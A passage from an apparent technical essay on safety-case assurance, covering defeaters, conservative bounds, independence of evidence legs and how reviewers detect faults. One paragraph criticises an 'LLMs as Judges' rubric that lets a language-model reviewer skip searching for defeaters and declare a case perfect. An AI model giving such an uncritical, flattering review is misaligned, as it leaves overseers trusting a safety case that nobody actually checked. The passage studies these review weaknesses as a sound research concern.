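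A developer can also remove a doubt by narrowing the claim. If a system sometimes fails in the cold, Goodenough and colleagues would accept either a repair or a new claim that the system works reliably above freezing. The new claim is honest as long as the operators know about the temperature limit and can keep to it. A reviewer should compare the wording of the top claim in the first and last versions of the safety case, because none of the calculations would show the change.

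A list of doubts still seems a better basis for a decision than a confidence figure calculated by multiplying their probabilities. If the list includes "nobody has checked whether both methods used the same specification", a reader can see that the question is open and judge how much it matters, which they can't do from a figure of 99.5%.

### Defeaters without a count

Assurance 2.0 uses defeaters but doesn't score them. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, the developer has to answer each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt that would not change the decision. Work on the case stops when the people responsible are confident that no credible doubt could still change the decision. These rules keep a developer from hiding one bad item among many good ones.

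A reviewer can also challenge independence with a defeater. For example, the reviewer attaches "both legs rely on specification version 3" to the sideclaim, and the developer has to reply with evidence. But the software tool for Assurance 2.0 treats every step as judged sound unless someone attaches a defeater to it. An unnoticed common cause therefore passes, and the record looks the same as if a reviewer had searched for one and found nothing. It would help to require an entry for each pair of legs that states who looked for common causes and what they checked.

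Deciding that a doubt is negligible is also a judgement, and a developer with a deadline may dismiss doubts too readily. But that judgement is written in words instead of hidden in arithmetic, so a reviewer can challenge it more easily than a weight in a network.

### Relying on conservative bounds

A regulator could use the lower Fréchet bound for every decision. The developer would then gain nothing by assuming independence or duplicating a leg, although relabelling a requirement as a leg would still raise the figure.

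For a claim with many requirements, though, the bound is often too low to support a decision. Ten required subclaims at 95% each give a range from 50% to 95%, from which a regulator with a 90% threshold can learn almost nothing. The bound is more useful for legs, but as with the cautious rule, the developer gets no credit for a second method.

A compromise is to start from the lower bound and give credit above it only where someone has measured the overlap between the legs. If a developer can show that static analysis caught a large share of the faults that testing missed in similar products, the assessor can use that share in the calculation. Without such a record, the second leg stays in the case as reassurance but doesn't change the figure. Developers would then have to prove the diversity they benefit from, which would be hard for those building new kinds of system, because they have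 no similar products to draw data from.

### How well reviewers detect these faults

Nobody seems to have published a trial that measures how often reviewers notice a duplicated report, a missing common cause or a requirement drawn as a leg. Gohar and colleagues tried their form on two systems, the drone and a circuit made of DNA, and left user studies for future work. Hobbs and colleagues found weak points in the one case they searched, but they couldn't tell from the search how many they had missed.

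Automated review has made no more progress on this question. *LLMs as Judges* sets out criteria for a language model that reviews safety cases. They include finding defeaters and judging how fragile the supporting parts are to changes, which is close to the removal test. But the instructions let the model skip the search for defeaters if it finds no issues, and explain why the case is perfect instead. That seems unwise for shared weaknesses, because each leg may be faultless when reviewed alone, and the weakness appears only when the model looks for something that would defeat two legs together.

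Researchers could test the steps described here with a simple trial. They could take forty safety cases, plant one known fault in each of twenty, and give all forty to reviewers who don't know which ones were altered. Some reviewers would use the steps and others would review as they normally do. The unaltered cases should include pairs of legs that miss different faults, because a reviewer who distrusts any second leg would catch all the false ones but also wrongly distrust the sound ones.
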